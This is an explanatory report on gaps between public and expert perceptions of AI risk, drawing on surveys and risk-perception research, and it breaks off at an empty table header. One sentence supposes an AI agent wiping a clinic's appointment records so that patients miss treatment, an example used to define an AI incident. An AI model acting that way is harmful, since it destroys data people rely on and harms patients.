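# Why the public and experts see AI risk differently, and what follows for oversight

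## What it means to disagree about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that normally requires human intelligence, such as writing text or software, answering medical questions or, increasingly, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People disagree widely about how dangerous these systems are, and some of that disagreement is between the general public and experts who study or build AI. In surveys the public is usually more worried, though on some questions experts expect more harm than the public does.

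Psychologists were measuring gaps between public and expert views of risk by the 1970s, with nuclear power and medical X-rays among the early cases, and researchers studying AI now borrow their methods. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "risk", which has several meanings. Two people can agree on every fact about a technology and still give different answers when a pollster asks how risky it is.

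### Risk as a number

Analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a bank's AI assistant has a one in two chance each year of leaking customer records, and a leak would cost $2 million. The risk is 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million a year. An AI system balancing a regional power grid would carry the same risk if it had a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a collapse that would cost $10 billion. Statisticians call this figure an expected value, the average annual loss over a very long run of such years.

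People have multiplied the probability of a harm by its severity since the 17th century, but calling the result "risk" is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, and notes that technical definitions have had almost no effect on how people use the word outside technical work. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk more loosely, as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves open how to combine them.

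A regulator with a fixed budget has to compare a leaky chatbot with a fragile grid, and multiplying probability by damage provides a common unit. But even some specialists in risk analysis dislike this method. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes that a risk is the whole list of scenarios that could happen, with the probability and consequences of each. Multiplying and adding up reduces that list to one figure, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can come out equal, as the grid and the bank do above. The list also includes an entry for scenarios nobody has thought of yet, which may matter a good deal for a technology as new as AI.

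### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula has no term for who bears the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so the formula favours concentrating the risk on one person. Many people would call that unfair without having made any mistake in the arithmetic.

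Consent is missing too. The bank's customers at least opened an account, but nobody asked the region's residents whether they wanted an AI system running their grid. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that people tend to choose individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, while society-wide risks tend to fall on people who did not choose them. Such risks are sometimes tolerable because people get something in return, as when drivers endanger one another but each gets to drive. People disagree about whether AI offers a similar bargain to someone who never uses it but may lose work or savings because of it.

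Risks also differ in whether anyone can undo the damage. A bank can refund money, but a death during a blackout is permanent, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to make repairs. This is one reason cautious people give disasters more weight than the formula does. A person offered a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death and a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths might well choose the first, although its expected toll is twice as high (0.001 deaths against 0.0005).

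Finally, the product doesn't show how well supported the probability is. The leak rate might rest on years of records from many banks. The grid figure can only be a judgment, since no one has watched such a system for 10,000 years. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a "frequency", which can be counted over repeated trials, from a "probability", which expresses a state of knowledge, but the multiplication treats both the same way.

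Defenders of the formula can partly answer this criticism by broadening its measure of severity to include unfairness or permanence. The broader measure would still leave out the wrong of exposing people to a danger without asking them, because that wrong occurs even if the danger never causes damage.

Measuring the severity of a risk also involves values. In *The Psychology of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic uses the example of American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first figure and a union leader the second, without either misreading the data. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) concludes that danger is real but "risk is socially constructed". Even so, once people have chosen a measure, an estimate can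 still be badly wrong.

Researchers use "risk perception" to mean how dangerous people judge something to be, as distinct from an estimate of its probability and harm. The term is a little misleading because it suggests that people see a risk either accurately or inaccurately, when much of what it covers is attitude and expectation.

### Who is disagreeing

In this report, "the public" means everyone without professional knowledge of AI, from daily users to people who avoid it, and an "expert" is a person with such knowledge. Each study defines "expert" differently, so a claim about what experts think means little unless the reader knows whom the researchers asked.

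Academic AI researchers often know the methods well but may not see what companies have not released. Insiders, who work at AI developers, usually have a stake in the systems' success and have private information about them that outsiders cannot easily check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Safety specialists study how AI systems fail or do harm and how to prevent it. They are well informed, but many presumably entered the field because they were already worried, which makes them an unrepresentative sample of AI researchers.

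Policy experts know law, economics or government, but may know little about how an AI model works. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts and usually no special training in AI. Their record is good evidence of skill, but it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, while the gravest claims about AI concern longer periods and events without precedent. Officials (legislators, regulators and civil servants) have to act on what everyone else tells them.

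These groups overlap. A safety specialist who works for a developer is also an insider, and a professor may consult for a company or advise a ministry.

### Four disagreements that look like one

Four people could be concerned about an AI tool that screens job applications, each for a different reason. The first thinks it will often reject qualified applicants. The second thinks it will rarely do so, but considers rejection by a machine a serious wrong. The third expects errors to be few and mild, but sees no benefit to applicants that would make up for them. The fourth has no objection to the tool, but does not believe the company will fix mistakes when it finds them. A pollster who asks only "how concerned are you?" would record all four as concerned and miss the differences between them.

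Careful people can keep disagreeing about how likely a harm is, even though this kind of disagreement seems the easiest to resolve because evidence bears on it directly. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside was safe, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was risky. Both answers were sensible given what each person knew. An insider who has tested an unreleased AI system may likewise know of a danger that others don't, and so may a clerk who has watched an AI tool mishandle real cases for a year.

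Disagreements about how bad a harm would be involve both facts and values. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI takes over, and more data should narrow that dispute. But more data will not settle how bad it is for a fifty-year-old translator to lose a profession and find other work at the same pay, because that depends on what people value.

People can agree completely on the harm AI might do and still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that measured these judgments separately. Members of the public and academic AI experts read short scenarios of what AI might do, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and rated how likely, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall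 each one was. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did but less risky, a pattern that a single question about worry would have hidden. The likelihood ratings apply to the scenarios themselves, which may be pleasant, and not to the chance of harm.

Trust in whoever manages a danger is part of estimating the risk, though it can seem like a separate, more political matter. Kaplan and Garrick express risk as a hazard divided by its safeguards. The ocean is the same hazard for a rowboat and a liner, but crossing it is far riskier in the rowboat. AI developers largely control the safeguards on their systems, and most of these safeguards were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed them in early 2026. Someone who thinks the companies will cut corners therefore has a reason to estimate a higher risk, even without disputing any technical claim about the systems.

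Treating the four kinds of disagreement as one leads to the wrong remedy. Slovic notes that attitudes often barely change when experts cite risk statistics. That is to be expected when people disagree about fairness or trust and the statistics are about likelihood.

### Which risks, and what counts as an incident

"AI risk" also covers very different things, and a person can be calm about some and alarmed about others:

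- Everyday harms: fraud, deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened), and biased decisions about matters such as jobs or loans.
- Job loss: AI systems taking over work that people do for a living, or driving down what it pays.
- Large accidents and misuse: a failure in critical infrastructure, a major cyberattack, or help for someone building a biological or chemical weapon.
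- Loss of human control: AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, up to the extinction of humanity.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list, though not evenly. Bengio and colleagues describe robust evidence for harms from AI-made media and for weaknesses in computer security, while the case for dangers that depend on future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Some experts think a loss of control could plausibly lead to human extinction. Others think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. They judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but they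 based this on research published before December 2025, and developers have since released much more capable systems.

Experts are also selective about which risks they assess. The 2026 edition of their assessment concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. Its contents page is therefore not a reliable ranking of what experts worry about.

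Another distinction is between harm that occurred and harm that could have. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, supplies the usual terms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. For example, it is an incident if an AI agent wipes a clinic's appointment records and patients miss treatment, but a hazard if an engineer cancels the command in time. Risk researchers also use "hazard" in an older and wider sense to mean any source of danger, so nuclear power is a hazard even when nothing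 goes wrong.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) used the OECD's incident records up to August 2026 and found harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. But Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the OECD has gathered its records from news outlets, so a rising total can mean more harm, more reporting, or both. The AI Incidents Database, a separate collection, also includes near harms, so its totals are not comparable with a count of harms alone.

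### Two simple stories

One common explanation of the gap between the public and experts is that the public is misinformed. Slovic describes the classic form of this view, in which experts are objective and analytic while everyone else is emotional and foolish. In Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), a scientist recalls professors who taught that the public's idea of risk was irrational and that scientists should educate people out of it. If this explanation holds for AI, the gap should lie mostly in judgments of likelihood, and it should shrink as people learn more. Older research on other hazards counts against it. When laypeople were asked how many people a hazard kills in a year, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates, but they judged its risk by other qualities, such as its potential for catastrophe. Those hazards had death records, which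 the larger AI risks lack, so the public could be plainly wrong about AI in a way that it was not about hazards such as X-rays.

A rival explanation is that experts play down the danger because their salaries, shares or research careers depend on AI. A variant is that insiders exaggerate the danger because a product that sounds frightening also sounds powerful. Slovic reports that affiliation is strongly correlated with risk judgments among both experts and laypeople, so there is some basis for suspecting bias. If experts play down the danger out of self-interest, people with a larger stake in AI should worry less, and insiders should worry least. But that pattern would not prove that self-interest shapes their judgment, because people who already think AI is safe are more likely to take jobs building it.

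## How large the gap is, and which way it runs

Both explanations are based on the assumption that the public is more worried than experts. That is true on most survey questions, often by a wide margin. But on some questions the two groups give nearly the same answer, and on a few the experts are more pessimistic, including the question that comes closest to a plain forecast of large-scale harm. An explanation of the gap has to account for these exceptions as well as the headline figure.

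### One set of questions for two groups

The fullest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that put the same questions to both groups in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 US adults with 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

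Only about half of the 39-point gap comes from greater pessimism among the public, 35% of whom expected a negative effect, against 15% of experts. The rest comes from people who expected good and bad in equal measure (33% of the public and 23% of experts) or were unsure (16% and 6%).

Pew also asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It found that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited, while 11% of the public and 47% of experts were more excited than concerned. The remaining 38% of each group felt both equally.

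The gap is even wider on personal prospects. When asked whether AI was more likely to help or harm them, 76% of experts expected to benefit, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected harm. This 52-point difference may involve very little disagreement about AI, because people were answering about their own lives. A machine-learning engineer and an illustrator could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers.

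When Pew asked whether AI would cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, 35% of the public thought this likely, compared with 20% of experts. 46% of experts thought it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. On this question at least, the two groups seem to disagree about what will happen, although Pew let each person decide what "major harm" meant.

### Where the groups agree, and where experts are gloomier

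The gap shrinks or disappears on some specific questions. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), 66% of the public and 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of both groups were as concerned about biased decisions. The public was much more worried than experts about job losses (56% against 25%) and about people losing touch with one another (57% against 37%).

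Inaccuracy and bias are faults in the technology, and experts see them firsthand. Job losses and loneliness depend on how employers and ordinary people use it, which AI experts have no special way of knowing. This explanation fits these four answers, but the public also worried somewhat more than experts about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, and neither is clearly a fault in the technology or a change in how people live.

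Questions about work produce an odder result. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall, and only 39% of experts did. Yet when Pew asked about particular occupations, the experts were often as gloomy as the public, and sometimes much more so:

- Cashiers: 73% of each group expected fewer jobs.
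- Journalists: 59% of the public and 60% of experts did.
- Lawyers: 23% of the public and 38% of experts.
- Truck drivers: 33% of the public and 62% of experts.
- Teachers: 43% of the public and 31% of experts.

Among experts, 51% believed that AI was already better than professional drivers at driving people around, but only 19% of the public agreed. Someone who thinks AI drives well has more reason to expect it to replace truck drivers. Technical confidence makes experts hopeful about AI in general, but it can also make them more pessimistic about a specific harm.

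Elections are another exception to the overall pattern. 61% of experts expected AI to harm American elections over the next 20 years, compared with 50% of the public, though part of the difference is that 23% of the public had no view. Hardly anyone in either group expected AI to help elections. Experts were also slightly more pessimistic about news, by 56% to 51%.

About six in ten US adults and 56% of experts were also more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In addition, 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Pew asked these questions before the presidential election of November 2024, so "the government" meant a different administration. A majority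 of experts can expect AI to do the country good and also think that the safeguards are too loose.

### How much the sampling matters

How much to make of the gap depends partly on how the pollsters found each group. Pew drew its public sample from a standing panel that it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. This is a probability sample, since nearly every US adult has some chance of selection. Of the panel members Pew invited to this survey, 91% took part, but Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or dropped out.

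A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. Pew corrects for some of this distortion by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, education and party. No census records how much each person distrusts technology, so Pew cannot weight for that. If people who distrust technology also avoid survey panels, the true level of concern could be somewhat higher than Pew found.

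Finding the experts was harder because no register of them exists. Pew's researchers listed everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, removed those living abroad, and found email addresses for 7,933 people. About one in eight completed the survey. The conferences included NeurIPS, a leading venue for technical research, but also trade shows and meetings on ethics, law and government. The "experts" might therefore include people who design algorithms, sell software or study discrimination.

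Nobody knows the true make-up of this profession, so Pew did not weight the experts' answers. Men in the expert sample were far more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country (63% against 36%), so a sample with equal numbers of each would have come out near 50% instead of 56%.

These weaknesses could change the size of the gap by several points, but they are very unlikely to have created it. If the experts on Pew's list were no more positive than the public, only 17% of them would expect a good effect. Since 56% of those who replied were positive, only about 11% of those who did not reply could have been. People who answered the email are unlikely to differ that much from people who ignored it, especially when Pew was offering a $25 gift card.

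### The public in 2026

Pew's expert survey is now two years old, but there are newer surveys of the public. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data, a website that publishes research and statistics on global problems, compares five US surveys from 2026. He included only polls with probability samples.

All five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. When Pew repeated its question in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, which telephones random numbers, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In an October survey by the polling company Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Only 9% were positive in a survey by Gallup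 and Bentley University. The fifth survey was by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

Roser points out that the ratio of concerned to excited people in Pew's surveys was about two to one in 2021 and is now more than five to one. This ratio exaggerates changes in opinion because so few people are excited. Between August 2024 and June 2026 it rose from 4.6 to 5.8, although the concerned share grew by only one point and the excited share fell by two. Most of the growth in concern came earlier, between 2022 and 2023. Pew also worded the question a little differently in 2021, opening it with a short definition of AI.

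The difference between the surveys depends more on the answers they offered than on the year. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% chose that in 2026. In Quinnipiac's survey, only 11% said neither more harm nor more good. The negative share is almost the same in both (52% in Pew, 55% in Quinnipiac), but the positive share is 9% in Pew and 34% in Quinnipiac. The comparison is rough because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about results, but it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would lean towards the positive side if they had to choose. The two results could therefore reflect much the same public opinion.

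Middle answers also affect the comparison with experts, but they can't account for the whole gap. In 2024, 38% of both the public and experts chose the middle option, so it left out the same share of each group. Those people may lean in different directions, but Pew did not ask them to choose a side.

Roser had good reason to be strict about samples. Anyone can join an opt-in online panel, often for a small reward, and some members answer carelessly or dishonestly. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which one in five US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same question to its own panel, and the figure was only 3%. An error of 17 points would leave a majority opinion recognisable, but it is nearly twice the 9% who are mainly excited about AI. The most striking claims from opt-in polls tend to be about small minorities like these.

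In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. That is true in a loose sense, but people can be concerned about a disaster they don't expect, as most people who buy fire insurance are. To learn how likely people think a disaster is, researchers have to ask for a number.

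### When the question is a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, asks for such numbers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It has surveyed the panel repeatedly since June 2025, putting the same questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified through their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts took their time in the early waves, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

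LEAP's experts are a different group from Pew's. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so more than half specialized in economics or policy. The same wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, participants in the ninth wave estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median estimate, the middle one when answers are ranked by size, was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

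So here the public expected considerably less harm than the experts did. This seems to contradict Pew's finding that 35% of the public and only 20% of experts thought major harm to humans likely. Pew's 35% is a share of people, while LEAP's 35% is the probability that a typical person gave, so the match is a coincidence. Other differences help to reconcile the results. Nearly two years of AI progress separate the surveys, and their experts came from different professions. Most importantly, LEAP's participants all had the same event in mind, while Pew's could have taken "major harm" to mean anything from mass unemployment to the end of civilisation.

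LEAP's threshold is also fairly low for such a long period. An airliner can carry more than fifty people, and a single event with that many deaths in 24 years would be enough. An expert could think that such an accident will probably happen and that AI will still do far more good than harm, and so consistently give the optimistic answer to Pew and the gloomy answer to LEAP.

The reversal is evidence against the idea that people worry about AI because they overestimate the chance of a disaster. On the one disaster that the institute defined precisely, the public's estimate was little more than half the experts'. Their worry must come at least partly from something else, perhaps other harms, such as lost jobs, or doubts about the benefits. This evidence is strongly suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from one question in one survey, and the respondents were not the people in Pew's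 sample.

The superforecasters, most of whom don't work on AI, gave a slightly higher figure than the experts. The comparison is useful because one might expect a much larger difference if the experts had been exaggerating the importance of their field, or playing down its dangers to protect it.

The institute also asked when the event would happen if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the superforecasters' 70% by 50% gives 35% by 2035. This is only a rough calculation, because the product of two medians isn't any real person's forecast, but it means that superforecasters see about as much danger in the next nine years as the public sees in the next 24. Both groups most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems,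 and few people outside those fields see how much software they already depend on.

### A much larger catastrophe

The ninth wave also covered a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For this question the institute described different futures and asked for a forecast in each. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts were:

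| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---:|---:|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional forecasts, so a headline that reported only the 10% would be wrong. An overall estimate would also have to account for how likely each future is, and for the futures in between. The table shows that much of the disagreement about catastrophe could be disagreement about how capable AI will become. Two people could accept the entire table and still differ fivefold about the danger over the coming decades if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

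The institute's summary of the wave gives these figures only for experts. The public may not be the calmer group this time, because a person can doubt that AI will cause an ordinary disaster and still fear an enormous one.

It could also take more than 70 years to find out how good a forecast for 2100 was. The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected the 2026 figure to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Bad forecasts of cybercrime would be a reason to trust the experts less, though good ones would not prove them right about catastrophes.

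### What AI researchers thought in 2023

The best-known figure for expert opinion on extinction comes from an older survey. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) analyses replies from 2,778 researchers, along with those from a smaller round in 2022. The 2023 replies date from the first year after ChatGPT's release, before AI systems could do much of what they do now, so they are best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

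In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so journalists and campaigners can accurately cite two very different numbers.

The mean is higher than the median because a few answers are very high. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5%, because the two middle answers are both 5%. The mean is 16.4%, mostly because of the 40% and the 80%. Without the 80%, the mean would fall to about 9%, while the median would still be 5%. No answer can be far enough below the median to offset the 80%, because a probability cannot be less than zero.

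The median better describes a typical researcher, but a government that trusted all of these researchers equally and wanted a single probability to plan with would have a reason to use the mean. Neither number shows how widely the researchers disagreed, with some seeing almost no danger and others putting the probability near 50%.

The median is also less stable than it looks, because researchers favour round numbers and their answers cluster at 5% and 10%. On this question, the median was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. When AI Impacts asked another random group about extinction or loss of power caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, 51% gave at least 10%, which was enough to raise the median to 10%.

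That second result should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Describing a specific route to extinction probably made it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues found that wording had an even larger effect when they asked about AI progress. The researchers they surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but did not expect the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

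About 68% of these researchers thought that good outcomes from AI better than humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. These results seem slightly inconsistent, but different random groups answered the questions about extremely bad outcomes and misunderstandings, and some researchers may have been thinking of mistaken worries, such as robots that hate people.

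Response rates are also a problem. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15% of them. In its *FAQ* on methods, the group defends this rate as better than the 4% that O'Donovan and colleagues got in a larger survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But they could only compare characteristics observable in advance, so they can't rule out that people already worried about AI were more willing to respond.

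This problem is greater in smaller and more selective studies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. About 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI catastrophe is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38%. Recruitment may explain some of that eightfold difference, but how much is unknown.

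In 2022 the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were well below the experts', but in 2026 their 70% for an accident that kills 50 people was slightly above the experts' figure. They have therefore not been generally relaxed or alarmed about AI, and the severity of the harm seems to matter as much as the type of forecaster.

### Percentages or odds

A survey that accompanied the tournament raises the most serious doubt about the public's answers on extinction. When the researchers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they showed others the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in ...", the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

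One in 15 million is about 0.0000067%, so the first answer is 750,000 times as large as the second. That is far larger than any ordinary difference of opinion. Many of these people evidently had no particular number in mind and worked one out from whatever the question provided.

Both versions bias people's answers. Someone who sees a box marked "%" will usually enter a whole number, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. A person who means "very unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may therefore write 1% or 5%. The list of rare events pushes estimates down by suggesting that extinction is about as unlikely as being struck by lightning. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result does not show which change mattered more.

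Because of this, we can't say whether the public rates the risk of extinction higher or lower than experts do. The public's answer of 5% is close to the experts' figures, but its answer of 1 in 15 million is hundreds of thousands of times lower than the 3% that the tournament's AI experts gave for AI alone. Experts may be vulnerable to the same effect, although practice with small probabilities presumably makes them less so.

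The forecast about an event killing 50 people is more reliable, because percentages work reasonably well for chances between about 10% and 90%, and all three groups' answers fall within that range. If the percentage format did inflate the public's answer, their true estimate would be below 35%, and the gap between them and the experts would be wider.

The main results below come from Pew's 2024 surveys, except in rows that list another source. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and all probabilities are medians.

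| Question | Public | Experts | Direction of the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% | Public gloomier |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% | Public gloomier |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% (52% in 2026) | 15% | Public more worried |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 43% | 15% | Public gloomier, but each person answers about a different life |
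| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 35% | 20% | Public gloomier |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs overall | 64% | 39% | Public gloomier |
| AI will reduce the number of truck-driving jobs | 33% | 62% | Experts gloomier |
| AI will harm US elections | 50% | 61% | Experts gloomier |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | Little difference |
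| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | None |
| More concerned that regulation will be too weak than too strong | About 60% | 56% | Little difference |
| Probability that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 (LEAP, 2026) | 35% | 62% (superforecasters 70%) | Experts expect more harm |
| Probability of human extinction by 2100 (tournament and its public survey) | 5%, or 1 in 15 million when asked for odds | 3%, from AI alone (superforecasters 0.38%) | Depends on the format |

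## How people judge an unfamiliar risk

The public's worry about AI depends on more than how likely people think a disaster is. Since the 1970s psychologists have used a method called the psychometric paradigm to find out what else affects how people judge a hazard. They ask people to rate many hazards on numerical scales, then look for the qualities that go with a high risk rating. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues set out the method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978).

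### Thirty hazards

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) reports how four groups judged the risk of thirty activities and technologies, from swimming and food preservatives to handguns and nuclear power. Three groups were laypeople: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, and members of the Active Club, a service club. The fourth was a small group of experts. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

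The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the thirty. The club members put it eighth, so laypeople also disagreed with each other. The experts thought nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but they thought X-rays more risky. More than thirty years later, *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) described the same pattern among radiation experts, who worried less than the public about nuclear power and nuclear waste and more about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas. This is hard to explain by saying that experts are calmer people, since X-rays worried them more.

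The experts seem to have meant something different by "risk" than lay people did. The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards, and the experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts were probably using "risk" to mean deaths per year. The lay ratings were only moderately related to the number of deaths.

One reason is that laypeople were also thinking about very bad years. When the researchers asked how much worse than average a disastrous year would be, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. (Prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer, which explains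 some of the gap between these figures.) For nuclear power, fear of disaster explained much or all of the mismatch between judged risk and deaths. But disasters are barely relevant to most of the thirty hazards, so the researchers needed a more general explanation.

### From nine scales to two factors

All four groups also rated each hazard on nine other qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether its effects are delayed, how well people understand it, how much control they have over it, and whether they think about it calmly or with dread. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more voluntary, more familiar and less likely to kill.

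The experts' average ratings on these nine scales were much like everyone else's. They agreed, for example, that nuclear power was involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic. But their judgments of *risk* were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. For the League members and students, the researchers could predict judged risk almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and each group's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

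Many of the nine scales overlapped. A hazard that people face voluntarily, for instance, is usually one they also consider well known and controllable. Factor analysis is a statistical method for dealing with such overlap. It looks for scales that rise and fall together and replaces each cluster with a single score, much as a school might combine marks in algebra and geometry into one mark for mathematics. Here it reduced the nine scales to two factors:

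- *Dread risk* is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfairly distributed.
- *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard feels new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

Each hazard then has a score on both factors, and nuclear power scores high on both. *Perception of Risk*, Slovic's 1987 review of this research, concludes that dread matters most. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people judge it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

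The map fits data from other countries fairly well. *Risk Perception in Poland* describes Norwegian and Hungarian studies that found similar factors, although Hungarians associated certain death with known risks, while Americans associated it with dreaded ones. Newer hazards fit less neatly. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed American ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophe, dread and fatality grouped together, as expected, but for two of the four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third factor. This could matter for AI because many people's fears about it concern control.

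### Where AI might go on the map

Researchers often place AI on this map without measuring its position. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for example, takes it from earlier work that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived control, and uses this as a premise for a study of driving safety. The premise is plausible, but "AI" covers anything from a spam filter to a system that escapes human control, and these would hardly share a position. The definitions of the two factors suggest something more like this:

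| Kind of AI risk | Dread | Unknown | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
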